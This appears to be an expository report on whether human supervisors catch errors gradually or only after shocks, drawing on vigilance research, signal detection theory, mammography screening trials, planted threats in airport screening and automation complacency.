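# Whether human supervision catches errors continuously or only after shocks

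## The question and the terms it needs

Human supervision is the practice of having one person or body check the work of another, or of a machine. A factory inspector pulls parts off a line, an auditor goes through a company's books, and a legislative committee questions the agency it funds. In this report, a *supervisor* is any person or body whose job includes noticing errors in this way. Researchers in psychology, safety science, management and political science disagree about when supervisors catch errors. Some hold that supervisors find and fix them all the time, in small steps, while others hold that errors pile up until an accident or a scandal forces someone to act.

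A *shock* is a single conspicuous failure that nobody can mistake for normal variation. *Drift* is a slow worsening in which no single step stands out. *Detection* is the moment a supervisor recognises that something is wrong, and *correction* is a change that removes the error or its cause. Years can pass between detection and correction, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

### Two claims

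The pessimistic position, or *shock claim*, starts from the limits of attention. People who watch for occasional faults detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and laboratories have measured it since 1948 (reviewed in *The vigilance decrement*, 2025). Managers who have seen nothing go wrong also become too sure of their methods, according to *Managing the Unexpected*, and the next problem then grows unnoticed.

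Institutions also delay correction. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe officials who have plenty of information but focus on one indicator and neglect the rest. Each year, their actions move further from what the full information would justify. Eventually they can no longer ignore the neglected facts and rush to catch up, often overcorrecting.

The shock claim is forceful because it doesn't require anyone to be lazy or stupid. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they work. They found that when factory supervisors put off preventive maintenance, often output rises at first because the machines keep running, and maintenance costs fall. Until the breakdowns come, everything the supervisors can observe suggests that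 they made the right decision.

The rival position, the *gradual claim*, is that most correction happens through many small changes that outsiders rarely notice. In political science it goes back to the incrementalists of the 1950s and 1960s, who argued that policy makers adjust a little from wherever they already stand. One reason, in Jones and Baumgartner's summary, is that small mistakes are easy to reverse. Incentives also encourage correction. A legislator who misreads the voters may lose the next election, and an executive who misreads the market sees the company's value fall. Jones and Baumgartner reject incrementalism as a general account, but they accept that the better such mechanisms work, the more smoothly decisions change.

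Research on individuals also supports the gradual claim. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2019), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, reviewed laboratory experiments on fast sensorimotor tasks and concluded that people are well equipped to detect and correct their own errors. Supervision is a rather different task, because a person correcting a slip of the hand knows what the hand was meant to do, while an inspector looking at someone else's work may not know what was intended.

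The two claims came closest to a direct clash in safety science, in a debate retold in *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019). The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory (1984) implies that nobody can keep long-run control of a system that is both very complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. Researchers on "high reliability organisations" replied with examples of organisations that run such systems with extraordinarily few accidents. In this tradition safety is a "dynamic non-event", because people constantly make adjustments and the visible result is that nothing happens. On this view, accidents are what remains after a great deal of successful correction. The debate ended in deadlock, and one reason Haavik and colleagues mention is that the two camps may have been discussing different kinds of organisation.

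### From error to correction

For supervision to remove an error, several things have to happen in order. A sign of the error has to appear, and someone has to see it and report it. Someone with authority has to accept that the report is true and worth acting on. Then someone has to change something.

"Only after shocks" can be true of any one of these steps and false of the others. A part that wears out invisibly gives no signal until it breaks, so even a perfect supervisor has to wait until then. More often there is a signal, but a later step fails. At one firm that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Each of them overstated the progress of his own subsystem and hid known defects, hoping that a colleague's would come out first and give him more time. The engineers had detected errors that their managers had not, so a study that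 dated detection from the managers' records would have put it far too late.

Reports can also arrive without leading to any action. Jones and Baumgartner write that there was plenty of information indicating problems at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq where prisoners were abused, but policy makers treated the matter as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of the abuse. The shock led officials to accept the problem, though it added little to what they could already have known.

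Supervisors who accept a report may still find it hard to act on. Jones and Baumgartner distinguish *cognitive costs*, which arise because people do not know that they have a decision to make, from *decision costs*, which arise because people who do know must still bargain to reach agreement. More vigilant inspectors would reduce only the cognitive costs. Some supervisors also choose to wait for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts "police patrols", in which the supervisor checks routinely, with "fire alarms", in which the supervisor relies on affected people to complain.

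### Seeing and reporting: the terms of signal detection

Psychologists have precise terms for the steps of seeing and reporting. For example, someone might sniff the milk each morning and tell the household whether it is off. Reporting that bad milk is off is a *hit*, letting it pass is a *miss*, and condemning good milk is a *false alarm*.

How often each of these occurs depends on two separate things. *Sensitivity* is how well the sniffer can tell sour milk from fresh, and a heavy cold lowers it. The *criterion* is how sour the milk has to smell before the sniffer speaks up. It is high for someone who hates waste and low for someone who was sick last week.

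*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes a worked figure whose numbers can be applied to sniffing milk. Suppose fresh milk scores 0 on average for sourness and spoiled milk scores 2, while individual sniffs vary around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here d′ = 2. A sniffer who rejects everything above 0.5 correctly rejects 93% of the spoiled milk (hits) and wrongly rejects 31% of the fresh milk (false alarms). Raising the criterion to 1.5 lowers false alarms to 7% and hits to 69%, but the sniffer is still just as good at telling spoiled milk from fresh. In practice researchers can't look up the averages, so they calculate d′ from the two rates, which here give 2 under either criterion. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm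 rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

The distinction has practical consequences. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it learned that the radiologists disagreed partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images once with a low criterion and re-examine the positive images with a high criterion.

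After a shock, a frightened supervisor will catch more errors without getting any better at telling errors from correct work, because lowering the criterion for flagging an error raises both hits and false alarms. To show that a shock improved a supervisor's judgement, we need the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

### Ten reviews of the same error

The claim that supervision catches errors gradually often rests on the idea that an error must survive each new check, even if it got past the earlier ones. Simple arithmetic shows when this reasoning is sound.

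Suppose a reviewer, Ada, checks a set of accounts every month. Each review has a 20% chance of finding any given error that remains, regardless of what happened at earlier reviews. The chance that an error escapes ten reviews is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so Ada has about an 89% chance of catching it by the tenth review, even though any single review will probably miss it.

Ben also catches 20% of errors at his first review, but half of the errors break a rule he has never heard of, so he will never catch them. He catches each of the others with probability 0.4 per review. After ten reviews, he has caught only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10) of all the errors, which is just under 50%. Starting from 1,000 errors, the expected totals are as follows.

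| Reviews completed | Errors Ada has caught | Errors Ben has caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 360 | 320 |
| 5 | 672 | 461 |
| 10 | 893 | 497 |
| 20 | 988 | 500 |

Repeated reviews catch as many errors as the formula predicts only when misses are independent, meaning that missing an error once does not make a second miss more likely. Ben's misses are not independent, and he cannot learn this from his own records. At his tenth review he finds about two errors and could easily conclude that the accounts are nearly clean, when about 503 errors remain.

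Ben also never gets tired, so he is as likely to catch the errors he can see in the tenth month as in the first, and no committee delays him. The errors he cannot see will still remain until a reviewer with different blind spots finds them or they do visible damage. The pattern that the shock claim describes can therefore arise even when attention does not fade.

### What each claim predicts

The delay before an error is discovered is the most direct thing to measure. If the gradual claim is right, supervisors find most errors soon after they are made, and the dates of discovery are spread over time. If the shock claim is right, errors are old when they are found, and discoveries cluster in the months after an accident, when investigators find many old errors together. But figures on delay mean little without an estimate of how many errors remain undiscovered, because the average covers only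 the errors found. With unlimited reviews, Ada takes five on average to find an error. Ben takes two and a half on average for the errors he finds, because he finds only the easy ones.

Jones and Baumgartner worked out a second test, based on the size of corrections. If officials weigh many independent indicators and respond in proportion, the sizes of their changes should form a bell curve, because sums of many independent influences tend towards one. In a simulation, they drew 10,000 values for each of five indicators, all far from bell-shaped. They then measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the extremes of a distribution are and is 3 for a bell curve. Adding the indicators with equal weight gave a kurtosis of 2.94. Giving one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each raised it to 5.65, with a great many tiny changes, a fair number of huge ones and few in between. Changes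 in United States budget authority from 1947 to 2003 follow this second pattern.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than Jones and Baumgartner claim. They pooled many spending categories because each series was short, and a mixture of calm and volatile categories will have fat tails even if the changes within each category follow a bell curve. Budget changes also don't always correct errors.

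*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) extends the method to successive stages of government in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. It uses L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to single outliers and is about 0.123 for a bell curve. In the American data, election results and newspaper coverage score between 0.22 and 0.30. Bills, hearings, executive orders and statutes score between 0.21 and 0.33, which is no real rise from the first stage. The two budget series score 0.48 and 0.54. Public attention therefore changes somewhat abruptly and budgets much more so, which fits the idea that the worst delays come after detection.

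Large, late corrections can happen without a shock. Baumgartner and colleagues compare government to the earth's crust, where friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and the plates can then slip violently without any extra push. They also cite work on French budgets since 1820 in which leaving out periods of war and occupation made the fat tails of the distribution only slightly thinner. The spread of sizes is therefore evidence about whether corrections come late and in lumps, but not about whether they follow shocks. It also doesn't rule out gradual correction. *A general empirical law of public budgets*, a comparison of many Western democracies, describes budgets as highly incremental, with occasional large changes. Whether small corrections make up most of the total depends on whether one counts the corrections or adds up their sizes.

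The third test compares error rates before and after a shock. If the gradual claim is right, the rate was already falling before the shock and keeps falling at about the same pace. If the shock claim is right, the rate was flat or rising before the shock and drops afterward. One year of data on either side is not enough to tell, because accidents tend to follow unlucky stretches, which usually end on their own. Reported errors are also a poor measure of actual errors, because people report more after a fright.

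All three tests need a fair sample of errors, which collections of famous cases do not provide. A shock leaves behind an inquiry, a death toll and often a name that people still recognise decades later, while a quiet correction may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Repenning and Sterman took their title from a car company engineer's remark that nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened. They observed that most organisations reward last-minute rescues over prevention, so the people with the best stories about correction are those who were present at crises.

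The distortion can be large. If supervisors quietly correct 950 of 1,000 errors and the other 50 end in a shock, 5% of corrections come after a shock. But if the record preserves every shock and only one in fifty quiet corrections, a historian will find 50 shocks and 19 quiet corrections, and will report that about 72% of corrections came after a shock. Studies of high reliability organisations have the opposite bias, because researchers pick those organisations for their good records. Neither kind of study includes errors that nobody has noticed yet.

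## How detection falls with time on watch and with the rarity of errors

The claim that supervision catches errors only after shocks starts with the fading attention of a single person, which researchers first studied in radar observers. During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while an observer watched a radar screen for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, recounts that the observers missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they had trained extensively and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

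### Mackworth's clock

In a task Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second, and reported each time it skipped a step. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred steps. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

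Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. The starting level and the size of the fall vary considerably between laboratories. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces curves from three early studies with about 30 signals an hour. Detection falls from about 85% to about 75% in one study, and from about 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

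Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. The half-hour break fully restored performance, and telling people how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline. Whether urging people to try harder helped is less clear than summaries of his work suggest. *The vigilance decrement* reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but that a telephone interruption helped. In Shalev's account, however, the voice on the telephone encouraged the volunteers to try harder after an hour, and detection rose sharply. Mackworth told another group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then expect more signals, but they did no better when it got there. The two accounts are compatible if the ringing, rather than the message, caused the improvement, but Mackworth's design can't separate the two effects.

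This result gives the shock claim mixed support. An outside event restored attention, as the claim predicts, but so did a scheduled rest, which didn't require anyone to miss a submarine first.

### Why detection falls

An observer who starts missing skips may have become less sensitive to them, may see them as well as before but apply a stricter criterion for reporting them, or may have lapses of attention. During a lapse, the observer thinks about something else for a few seconds, and the pointer's movement has no effect on the response.

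False-alarm rates only partly show whether hits fell because of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses of attention. Lower sensitivity tends to raise false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion and lapses both reduce them. Suppose an observer with d′ = 2 reports 84% of signals and gives a false alarm on 16% of normal events. If the observer stops paying attention for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses, hits drop to 67% and false alarms to 13%. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 1.6 and a stricter criterion, even though the observer's sensitivity and criterion while paying attention have not changed.

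Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published experiments in which only the criterion changed, and Jane Mackworth and Taylor published experiments in which sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* follows the dispute from there. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that the criterion almost always gets stricter with time and often accounts for the whole decline. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority.

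That last result may partly reflect how researchers calculate d′. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms, and a rate that starts at zero can't fall. A stricter criterion then looks just like lost sensitivity. Suppose an observer's true d′ is 4 throughout, and a stricter criterion lowers hits from 80% to 70%. The true false-alarm rate falls from 0.08% to 0.03%, but with 500 normal events in each period, the researcher will most likely record no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ doesn't work with a rate of zero, so researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead. Calculated that way, d′ falls from 3.9 to 3.6, and the researcher reports a loss of sensitivity even though the observer's true d′ hasn't changed.

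A better method is to vary the strength of the signals. If the skips ranged from barely visible to unmistakable, the share of "yes" answers plotted against skip size would form an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, because observers need a bigger skip before they answer "yes". Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top end, because an inattentive observer misses even a huge skip. The bottom end reflects how often observers guess "yes" when there is nothing to see.

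In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) applied this method to a visual task. They compared the first and last blocks of trials for 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. The results therefore partly support each side of the dispute. But in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley summarise this and similar studies and attribute most of the fall in detection to the criterion. A newer experiment is less favourable to that view. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch a stream of images and report those that stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. These signals made up 10% to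 20% of the images, far more than in most real monitoring. Over time, the criterion became stricter and d′ fell, but the experiment could not separate lapses from a true loss of sensitivity, for the reason given above.

Most supervisors judge whether figures, documents or readings make sense, and the laboratory evidence that detection falls over time is much weaker for these judgements than for tasks like spotting slightly longer flashes. Gyles and colleagues showed people a column of four three-digit readings every second and a half and asked them to spot those from an abnormal source. The readings came from a normal source on 80% of trials and from an abnormal one, with a different average, on the rest. Between the first four minutes and the last four, lapses became more common and guesses leaned further towards "no". But people also got better at estimating the average, and the net effect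 on their responses was small. Results from earlier experiments on such tasks vary widely. In one from 1984, people watched pairs of digits for those that fitted a rule, and their detection fell over time with a simple rule but rose with a more complicated one.

### Mammograms by the million

Early critics doubted that the clock test resembled real watchkeeping. One of them, Elliott, noted that close simulations of sonar and radar search never produced the pattern of decline seen in the laboratory. Performance sometimes fell slowly over two hours, but more often it held steady. The best evidence on this point now comes from breast cancer screening.

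In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms, working through batches of around 40 women. If readers tire as Mackworth's volunteers did, the women at the end of a batch get two tired readers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having one reader go through the batch backwards, so that a fresh reader would see the women whom the other reader reached last. A computer randomly chose the reading order for each batch. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women.

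Reversing the order made no difference. The two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read them in the same order. They recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women for further tests, respectively, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48% of cases. At 30 of the centres the second reader may have known the first reader's decision, which could have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader was blinded.

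The randomised comparison doesn't directly show that readers stay alert, because reversing the order might fail for other reasons. To test alertness more directly, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis of how the first reader's decisions changed with position in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer at the fortieth case were 0.99 times the odds at the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.05. This interval rules out a fall from detecting 90% of cancers at the start of a batch to 80% at the end, a relative fall of 11%, but it does not rule out a fall of a few per cent.

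Meanwhile, the share of women the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the first position in the batch to 4.6% at the fortieth. That is 18 fewer women per thousand, with no measurable loss of cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers' criterion may have become stricter, as in the laboratory, but from a very low level. Only about a fifth of the women recalled in the trial turned out to have cancer. When a reader recalls women on faint suspicion, the least suspicious cases are nearly all healthy, so hardly any cancers are missed if the reader stops recalling them. The same shift would be harmful in a reader who recalled only the obvious cases.

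Experience probably helps explain why these professionals did not decline as volunteers do. Readers in the English programme examine at least 5,000 cases a year, and a study of closed-circuit television operators also found the experienced ones less prone to the decline. Readers also get feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers. They compare their results with their peers' and take an annual test, and each month their centre reviews cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Real patients also give readers a different incentive from the one volunteers have in a laboratory. The trial did not vary any of these things, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Short sessions are a weak explanation, because a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for most of the usual decline to appear.

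How long the signal lasts may matter at least as much. Anyone whose attention lapses when the clock pointer skips has missed the skip for good. A mammogram stays on the screen, so a reader who drifts off for five seconds can look again and loses only those five seconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when signals persist. If he was right, the vigilance decrement is a danger mainly for supervisors who watch passing events, such as those on a live video feed or a control room display, and much less for those who review files at their own pace.

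### How rarity moves the criterion

A detection rate can stay flat and still be low. Readers who missed a third of all cancers from the first case to the last would show no decline. In England, screening finds about 8.6 cancers per thousand women screened, and doctors diagnose a further 2.9 per thousand between screening rounds. Some of these later-diagnosed cancers grew after the screening, and readers missed the others.

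One reason observers miss errors is that errors are rare. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women in the trial had a cancer that screening found, and observers who rarely meet an error have good reason to doubt that they are looking at one. This would apply even to a fully rested observer in the first minute of the job.

To see how large the effect can be, imagine a dairy inspector who sniffs cartons of milk. Let *p* be the share of cartons that have gone off. The inspector should reject a carton if the expected gain from catching bad milk is greater than the expected loss from throwing away good milk. The stakes for bad milk are the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss, because rejecting the carton secures one and avoids the other. The stakes for good milk are the value of a correct rejection (which here means passing a good carton) plus the cost of a false alarm. So the inspector should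 reject when

(chance that it is bad) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > (chance that it is good) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm).

Both chances depend on how common bad milk is and on how the carton smells. Let β be the number of times more likely that smell is from a bad carton than from a good one. The odds that the carton is bad are then β × p/(1−p). Substituting this and rearranging gives the smallest β at which the inspector should reject:

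β* = [(1−p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The first bracket reflects how rare bad cartons are, and the second reflects the stakes. Suppose the stakes are equal. If half of the cartons are bad, β* is 1, and the inspector should reject any carton that smells more like bad milk than good. If one carton in a hundred is bad, β* is 99, and the inspector should reject a carton only if a bad one is at least 99 times as likely as a good one to smell that way.

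We can turn this into hits and false alarms with the earlier sourness scale, where d′ is 2. The best cutoff on that scale is d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the table, "stakes" means how many times more is at stake with a bad carton than with a good one.

| Share of cartons that are bad | Stakes | Best cutoff | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
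| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

When the share of bad milk cartons falls from half to one in a hundred, the ideal inspector catches 10% of them instead of 84%. The inspector's sense of smell is just as good as before, and letting nine in ten bad cartons through is the right decision if passing a bad carton is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one.

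If missing a bad carton is sufficiently worse than throwing out a good one, the best cutoff returns to 1.0 and the inspector again catches 84% of the bad cartons. Out of 10,000 cartons with 100 bad ones, the inspector now catches 84 but also throws out 1,571 good ones, whereas the strict inspector threw out about 5. An organisation that wants its supervisors to catch rare errors therefore has to accept a lot of false alarms and make sure that supervisors don't suffer for raising them. If a manager complains about every wasted carton and never hears about the customers who get sick, the inspector will try to avoid waste and will miss more bad cartons.

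Rarity may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. A volunteer who expects frequent signals gradually learns that they are rare and adopts a stricter criterion for reporting one. Both *Vigilance and Target Detection* and Gyles and colleagues favour this explanation for the stricter criterion. If so, some of the decline with time is a fairly sensible response to experience rather than fatigue, and more rest would not cure that part.

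### People who search for rare things

People do respond to rarity in roughly this way. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) asked volunteers to report any row of six disks in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both increased with that share, as they would if people were using a looser criterion.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for targets in a task that resembled X-ray screening of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

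Under the formula, an ideal observer with d′ = 3 and equal stakes would miss about 7%, 22% and 51% of targets at those three rates. The volunteers' miss rates changed in the same direction, but by less. The comparison is rough because the volunteers also gave up searching sooner when targets were rare, and people who stop early miss targets they never judged. Stopping early is harder to defend as rational if the person in charge wants each bag searched properly.

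Rarity can also raise the miss rate of professionals with real patients, who have more to lose than volunteers looking for a pretend weapon. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at an urban hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% in the single session.

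This is strong evidence that radiologists miss cancers they are able to see, but it's less conclusive about why. In the special session, they knew they were in a study, and a false alarm wouldn't bring a healthy woman back for an unnecessary biopsy. Both could have loosened their criterion even without the change in prevalence. The study was also small. Still, the gap of 18 percentage points is much larger than any decline through a batch that the English trial could have failed to detect. For mammography at least, the rarity of cancer seems to be a bigger problem than the length of the watch.

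This gives the shock claim a second mechanism. When supervision works and errors become rare, each remaining error is more likely to be missed. A shock would make errors feel common again, and supervisors would flag them more readily until the memory faded.

### When rarity has the opposite effect

Other research suggests that rarity can have the opposite effect, leading people to flag cases they would earlier have passed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, people started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Neither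 warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it stopped it.

Here, rarity made people more willing to report a problem, the reverse of what happened with the mammograms. Part of the reason may be that the tasks differ. A suitcase either contains a weapon or doesn't, and the difficulty is finding it. People can easily see a dot on the border between blue and purple, but they have to decide whether it counts as blue. With few blue dots for comparison, a bluish purple one stands out.

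Feedback seems to matter more. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tried to produce both effects with similar tasks. When they told people after each answer whether it was right, rarity made people more conservative. When they gave no feedback, rarity made people more liberal, so that they counted a wider range of things as targets. Feedback ties an observer's definition to a fixed standard, and an observer who learns that most alarms are false has a reason to raise fewer of them. Without feedback, an observer can only judge a case against others seen recently.

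Supervisors in real jobs often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman finds out within weeks, when the biopsy comes back clean, but one who misses a cancer may not find out for a year or more, if at all. This imbalance should raise the radiologist's criterion for flagging a case. Managers who review colleagues' conduct and committees that review research proposals seldom get clear feedback on either kind of mistake, so their definition of a problem is more likely to widen.

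The widening also makes historical records harder to interpret. Suppose an inspectorate reports 200 violations every year for a decade. Nothing may have improved, or serious violations may have become much rarer while inspectors filled the gap with minor ones they would once have ignored. In the second case, the record would not show the kind of steady improvement that the gradual claim predicts. Testing this would require giving today's inspectors a sample of old cases and checking whether they judge them by the same standard as the original inspectors did.

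### Planting errors on purpose

If rarity causes misses, one remedy is to make errors less rare by adding fake ones. Many airports do this with software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was planted.

The formula shows why this might work. If one bag in a million contains a real threat, d′ is 3, and a missed threat and an unnecessary search count as equally bad, an ideal screener would catch only about 0.1% of threats, because nearly every suspicious shape would be harmless. If the software plants a threat in one bag in fifty, and the screener can't tell planted threats from real ones, the hit rate rises to 58%. Real screeners consider a missed bomb worse than an unnecessary search, so the 0.1% figure is far too pessimistic. But planted images give screeners a reason to flag more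 bags without anyone having to settle how much worse a miss is.

Experiments support the idea, although with a different schedule. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals did better later, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new American screeners at the end of their training. The screeners first searched three blocks of simulated bags without feedback, and at most 5% of the bags contained a threat. In the next block, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners received feedback after each one. In a final block, threats were rare again. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when threats were frequent, and they did better in the last block than in the first three. They had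 also become more willing to report a threat, so part of the gain presumably came with more false alarms. The design can't separate the effect of frequent threats from that of feedback, or show whether the benefit would last through a week of ordinary shifts.

Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how many real errors get through, which Ben could not do from his own records. If screeners catch 80 of 100 planted knives and also find 4 real ones, there were probably about 5 real knives and one got past them. The estimate holds only if the real knives are as hard to spot as the planted ones. It gives no information about a type of weapon that nobody has put into the image library, and a screener who has caught every planted gun for a year may never have seen a weapon of that type.

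## Supervising machines that are usually right

Unlike airport screeners, who search each bag themselves, many supervisors watch a machine do the work and step in only when it goes wrong. A pilot monitors an autopilot, for example, and a programmer monitors an AI agent that writes code. A reliable machine rarely makes errors, and rare errors are easier to miss. The supervisor also stops doing the work, which causes other problems.

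### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, the operator's role is usually to watch the automatic system and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves people with the hardest part of the job and takes away the experience they need to do it.

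Operators who only monitor a plant lose practice at controlling it. When an experienced operator changes a setting by hand, the plant's output moves smoothly to the new level, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. After years of only monitoring, an operator may control the plant like a beginner, and in an emergency may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, which people learn only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

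Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. People who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no time for that, so even a highly skilled one starts with little information.

Bainbridge was too pessimistic about people's ability to keep watch. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that nobody can effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, but detection in Mackworth's clock task fell by only about 10%. Her other points about monitoring apply even to an alert operator. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, as when a pump works harder to keep a leaking tank full, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump can no longer keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.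 And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Automation complacency* is researchers' term for reduced checking of an automated system that has been reliable so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in two experiments with 40 people and a simple flight simulation, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail.

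Twenty-four volunteers used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges. When a gauge went wrong, the computer usually turned on a red light and fixed the fault. Sometimes it missed the fault, and the volunteer then had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant condition, the computer caught 14 faults in every block for half of the volunteers and 9 for the other half. In the varying condition, it switched between 14 and 9 every block. Both groups were about equally good at first at catching the faults that the computer missed. Detection rose above 80% after the fourth block in the varying condition but stayed low in the constant condition.

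When the gauges were the only task, people detected the faults very efficiently, and varying the computer's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears in people who have nothing to do but watch. In the simulator, people missed faults because they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. This small shock restored some attention among volunteers for whom the computer's reliability had been constant. They detected more faults than before, but never as many as volunteers for whom it had varied.

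### How often one ought to look

Calling people complacent implies that they checked less often than they should have. Parasuraman and Riley's research review similarly defines "misuse" of automation as over-reliance on it. Both judgments depend on how much reliance is right, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like these rarely establish that. Someone with two other tasks who stares at a reliable computer is wasting attention. Even someone who checks as often as they should will miss faults that come and go between checks, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would need to know how often people should check and record how often they actually did.

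Each fault in the simulator lasts ten seconds, so someone who glances at the gauges every ten seconds catches every fault, and someone who glances every 40 seconds catches a quarter of them. At either rate, finding a fault the computer missed takes about 30 glances on average if the computer misses two per block, and about nine if it misses seven. Neglecting the gauges may therefore have been reasonable with the more reliable computer, especially as the researchers had told the volunteers to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

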